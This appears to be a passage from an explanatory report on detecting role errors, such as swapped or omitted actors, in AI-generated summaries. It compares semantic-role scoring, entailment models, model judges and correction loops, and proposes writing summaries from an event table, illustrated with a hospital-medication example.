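Comparing answers from the source and the summary works only if the model that answers the questions reads the roles correctly. The method also misses omitted actors. If the summary says "the prescription was misread", the software can ask what was misread, and the answer is the same in both texts. Questions generated from the source, such as "Who misread the prescription?", would reveal the omission. But a long source produces a huge number of questions, and a good summary should leave most of them unanswered.

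### Comparing actors, acts and affected parties

Software can also extract the roles from both texts and compare them. Early versions used the subject, verb and object of each sentence, which fails on passive sentences such as "the doctor was warned by the nurse", where the subject is not the actor. *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) describes SRLScore, which identifies the actor whatever the grammar. It turns each statement into a list of up to seven parts: the actor, any negation, the action, the affected party, the recipient, the time and the place.

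For each fact $f_s$ in the summary, the software looks for the source fact $f_r$ that supports it best. The support is the weighted average similarity of their parts, counting only the parts $i$ that the summary's fact contains:

$$S(f_s \mid f_r) = \frac{\sum_i w_i \,\text{sim}(f_s^i, f_r^i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A summary's score is the average of its facts' scores. The scores below, calculated by hand for the same source, use equal weights and a similarity of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.

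| Retelling | Actor | Act | Affected party | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The doctor was warned by the nurse" | nurse | warned | doctor | 1.00 |
| "The doctor warned the nurse" | doctor | warned | nurse | 0.33 |
| "The doctor was warned" | (none) | warned | doctor | 1.00 |
| "The doctor got a warning from the nurse" | doctor | got | warning | 0.00 |

The method catches the role swap, which word overlap couldn't do. It ignores missing parts so that leaving out a date doesn't count as an error, but this means that leaving out an actor isn't penalized either. It also rejects the correct paraphrase because "got" is a different verb. Looser matching helps with synonyms, but not always enough. In one real summary, the head of an advertising firm "will resign", where the source has "is to step down". Human raters accepted the summary, but SRLScore gave it 0.10. Another summary changed the cricketer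 Chris Tremlett's first name to James and scored 0.87 because everything else matched.

Across three sets of news summaries, SRLScore's average correlation with human ratings was 0.43, compared with 0.15 for ROUGE-1. It took 2.35 seconds per text, or 19.32 seconds with a step that identifies whom pronouns and descriptions refer to. Its main advantage is that a person can see which part failed to match, whereas most other methods give only a number.

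### Entailment models

Entailment models seem suited to checking faithfulness because they decide whether one text follows from another, but early ones had the same weakness as ROUGE. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) tested four of them, including one based on BERT, on pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". The models tended to accept any second sentence made of words from the first, and in most cases their accuracy was barely above 0%.

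Later models learned from examples closer to real summaries, and general language models now do much of the work. Lee and colleagues compared several kinds of check with the human judgements in the FRANK dataset. The numbers are correlations, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The CNN/Daily Mail summaries have several sentences, and the XSum summaries have one.

| Check | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
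|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (ROUGE-1) | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Entailment (FactCC) | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Questions and answers (QAFactEval) | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Model judge (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The model judge did best on both, though only narrowly on the longer summaries. These figures cover every type of error, so they don't show which check is best at detecting role errors.

### Model judges on novels

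In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested whether model judges can check summaries of whole novels rather than short news articles. They hired 14 people who had already read at least one of 26 books from 2023 and 2024. Five models summarised each book in parts and merged the results, and GPT-4 split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. The share marked faithful ranged from 69% for Mixtral to 91% for Claude 3 Opus.

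The researchers sorted 205 of the unfaithful claims by subject, giving some more than one label. Of the labels, 38.6% were for the state of a character or relationship, 31.5% for events and 11.2% for causes and effects, including motives. According to one summary, a man became a suspect because the murders were so meticulous, but the real reason was that he had abused his girlfriend. Role errors appeared under several labels. For example, the researchers labeled as "state" a claim that Phillip Hardwicke, believed dead, turns out to be alive, when the survivor is Bella Hardwicke. One reader complained that in another summary Diana commits a murder that an assassin commits in the book.

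Two models then judged 723 claims from seven of the books, 69 of which were unfaithful.

| Judge | What it saw besides the claim | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Nothing | 16.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Five passages found by a keyword search | 24.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Passages that the human readers had cited | 25.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | The whole book | 38.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | The whole book | 58.2 |

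The best judge scored 58.2, which is about what a judge would score if it caught 58% of the unfaithful claims and 58% of its warnings were right. This made it too unreliable to replace the readers. Confusing characters accounted for 12.8% of its mistakes, so a judge can make the same error it is supposed to catch. It caught none of the unfaithful claims in Claude's own summaries, but there were too few of those to conclude much.

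The result for cited passages is a reason not to check a claim only against the line it came from. Readers who know the book can choose a short quotation that is enough evidence for them, but a judge given only that quotation may be unable to identify who "he" is.

Human checking was expensive. Each reader received $200 for checking five summaries, or $40 per summary, and the work took about 11 hours on average.

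### Errors that careful readers miss

Shorter texts take less work to check, but people still overlook errors in them. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024), a separate project from the short-story study with nine writers, collected 96 summaries of 32 Reddit stories that averaged fewer than 800 words. Three groups checked the summaries: hired annotators who went sentence by sentence, three of the researchers, and other annotators who reviewed possible errors suggested by GPT-4.

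The hired annotators found errors in 35 summaries. After the researchers combined all three sets of findings and removed the false alarms, the total rose to 60. Some of the errors that only one group noticed were role errors:

- In one story, Margot collects some tracking devices and Jane throws them out of a car window. The summary has Jane forcing Margot to throw them. Only the hired annotators caught this.
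- In another, a man turns a woman down and his husband calls her "Karen". The summary attributes both acts to the same man. Only the annotators with GPT-4's suggestions caught this.

The three researchers missed both, despite spending about ten hours on the task. GPT-4's suggestions helped people find more errors, but people also accepted false suggestions. In one case they wrongly agreed that a character wasn't the victim of a curse.

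None of the automatic methods reached 70% balanced accuracy, the measure used for the judges in *DIAL-SUMMER*. Guessing scores about 50% on this measure. GPT-4 scored 58% when prompted about a whole summary, and the method from *FABLES*, which first splits the summary into claims, scored 65%. Claude 3, prompted directly, approved 95% of the summaries.

Newer judges do better. In *LongNovel*, where half of the summaries contain errors, GPT-5.2 scored 79% on texts of about 16,000 tokens and 74% on texts of about 100,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 76% to 67%, while DeepSeek-v4-flash rose from 79% to 83%. There are only 100 summaries of the longest texts, so each score on them could be off by seven or more percentage points. A majority vote among the three models was no better than DeepSeek alone. Unlike the scores in *DIAL-SUMMER*, the *LongNovel* scores don't separate role errors from other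 errors.

### Results by error type

Bai and colleagues planted single errors in correct summaries and asked models to name the type of error or say there was none. The table shows how often each model was right without a worked example in the prompt. The last row shows a small model, Qwen3-8B, after training on 15,660 examples made in the same way.

| Model | Entity errors | Coreference errors, including merged people | Reversed causes or order | Correct summaries |
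|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 50% | 3% | 85% |
| o3 | 62% | 44% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 42% | 17% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 38% | 27% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76% | 9% | 27% | 81% |
| Trained checker (Qwen) | 92% | 100% | 89% | 88% |

Reversed links were the hardest error type for four of the five untrained models. But a model that detected a reversal and labeled it a predicate error would be marked wrong, so these models may detect more reversals than they label correctly. The test contains only 30 reversed links and 21 entity errors, too few for small differences to be meaningful.

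Omissions, such as a missing actor, are also hard to detect. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) describes small models trained to check summaries of bug reports, in which users tell developers how a program failed. The models were good at finding the faulty section, with an F1 of 0.89 for the steps that reproduce the failure. But 73 of the 163 mistakes the researchers examined involved missing or implicit information that is hard to notice.

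### Whether artificial errors resemble natural ones

The trained checker learned from planted errors and was tested on planted errors, where it led the best untrained model by 28 percentage points. That lead almost disappeared on FRANK, whose errors come from real summarisation systems. The checker scored 77.2%, compared with 76.5% for GPT-5 without an example and 77.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with one. Bai and colleagues had to score FRANK differently because its error types overlap, so the two comparisons aren't strictly equivalent.

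Planted errors are popular because they are easy to produce and already labeled. FactCC, from *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), was trained on sentences in which a program had changed a name, number or pronoun. One change replaced a coach's name with another name from the article, producing "Charlton coach Bordeaux had said". *Falsesum* (2022) describes a more sophisticated method that extracts who did what to whom, removes one participant or detail from each fact, and has a model write a false summary.

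*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) compared planted errors with those made by actual summarisation models and found a different mix. Checkers trained on the planted errors did poorly on the real ones. This result is old, and today's language models can plant subtler errors than a program that replaces names.

*LongNovel* provides more recent evidence for training on planted errors. Qwen3-8B scored 57% on the 16,000-token texts before training, 58% after training on errors that models had made naturally, and 77% after training on both natural and planted errors. But the test also contains planted errors of the same kind, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with how the researchers plant them.

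Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025) offer a fairer comparison in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* because they tested on errors that real models had made. To train a checker, they planted errors in two ways. In the hospital story, the direct way would be to swap the names in the correct sentence "Lim warned Dr Hale". The indirect way would be to rewrite the whole file so that Dr Hale warns Lim, then have a model summarise the false file. The checker learns to reject the resulting sentences by comparing them with the original file.

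The indirect method raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's balanced accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The direct method raised it by 7.2 points, or by 9.6 when a much larger model planted the errors. The indirect method probably works better because a summary of a false file contains fluent sentences that a model would naturally write, while a direct edit can leave an odd sentence. The error about Jane and Margot reads naturally in this way, and swapping two names in the story would not produce a sentence in which Jane forces Margot to act.

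None of these studies measured natural role swaps separately, but artificial swaps are useful for testing a checker before buying or using it. If the checker approves both "Lim warned Dr Hale" and "Dr Hale warned Lim" for the same source, it is unsuitable for accident files. A checker that passes this test may still miss subtler errors.

### Correcting a finished summary

Lee and colleagues had one model both find and correct errors by alternating between two roles. As a critic, it rated a summary's faithfulness from 1 to 5. If the rating was below 5, it switched to the editor role and rewrote the summary. The loop stopped at a rating of 5 or after five rounds. The two roles ran in separate sessions because far fewer edits succeeded when they shared one.

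Repeated critique and editing should suit role swaps better than replacing one name at a time, since the editor can rewrite the whole sentence and the critic gets another chance to catch errors like "Lim warned Lim". Summaries improved by about 50% on QAFactEval between the first and last rounds. Correctly naming the type of error also helped with predicate, entity and out-of-article errors. The models identified coreference and discourse-link errors too rarely to show whether naming them helps, so the study provides little evidence about errors that merge two people or reverse cause and effect.

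Its "editing success rate" also sounds better than it is, because it counts the faulty summaries that the model changed, whether or not the change was right. Llama 3.3 70B reached 98.6% on FRANK by this measure. The faithfulness scores have limits too. On a second dataset, Llama's corrections scored higher on QAFactEval than corrections by people, which could mean that Llama's were better, but may just as well mean that QAFactEval isn't accurate enough to tell which were better. The paper also reports that some final summaries were still wrong.

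### Writing from an event table

It may be easier to prevent role errors than to find them in fluent prose. One way is to record the events in a table and write the summary from that:

1. Number the lines of the source.
2. Give every act its own row, with its actor, affected party, time and source line. If the source only reports a claim, enter the claim as the act, as in "Lim said that Brandt misread the prescription".
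3. Write "unknown" wherever the source doesn't name the actor.
4. Compare the rows with the source, reading enough of the surrounding text to identify everyone.
5. Write the summary from the table, with the source out of view, and put the row numbers after each sentence.
6. Check each sentence against its rows, and make sure that no actor has disappeared.

Part of the table for the hospital story would look like this:

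| Row | Actor | Act | Affected party | Time | Source line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brandt | Misread the prescription | Not stated | Not stated | 2 |
| 2 | Lim | Warned about the dose | Dr Hale | After row 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Dr Hale | Ordered the injection | Lim | After row 2 | 3 |
| 4 | Lim | Injected the full syringe | Mr Osei | After row 3 | 4 |
| 5 | Unknown | Admitted to intensive care | Mr Osei | After row 4 | 5 |

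A summary might then read, "Lim warned Dr Hale about the dose, but Dr Hale ordered the injection anyway (rows 2 and 3)." The row numbers let readers find the evidence quickly. Row 5 keeps the model from adding that Dr Hale admitted Mr Osei, which is likely but not in the source. The table also needs a column for causes, filled in only where the source gives one.

Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure. Several of its steps have some support, mostly from other tasks.

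| Step | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model labelled fields | About two thirds fewer errors in basketball reports, from a log that already had the fields | Five or six times as much input |
| Writing without the source in view | Better answers about causes from a causal graph alone, but no test on summaries | At least one more run of the model |
| Citing evidence for each sentence | Without it, Bai and colleagues' Llama-based checker fell from 91% to 70% on planted errors | Longer output |
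| Checking sentence by sentence | Without it, the same checker fell to 61% | Longer output |
| Marking unknown actors | None | A few words per row |

Checking a summary cost less than one cent with Bai and colleagues' trained models and about five cents with GPT-5. Human checkers cost more. Subbiah and colleagues paid each annotator about a dollar per short story summary, while Kim and colleagues paid $40 for a novel. The cost for an accident file would probably be between those two amounts, and somebody also has to check the table.

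That check matters because comparing the summary with the table won't catch an error that is in both. If the model enters Lim as the person who misread the prescription, the summary will repeat the mistake and every later comparison will pass. A person who sees the completed row may also accept it, as the annotators accepted some of GPT-4's false suggestions. For acts that determine who was at fault, it would be safer for the reviewer to fill in the actor from the source before seeing the model's answer, just as an officer should write notes before opening an AI draft.

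Most files contain only a few such acts, so a hospital or insurer could start with those rows and leave the rest to the model. A fair test would run the same model on the same files with and without the table, then have people who don't know which method produced each summary count the role errors.
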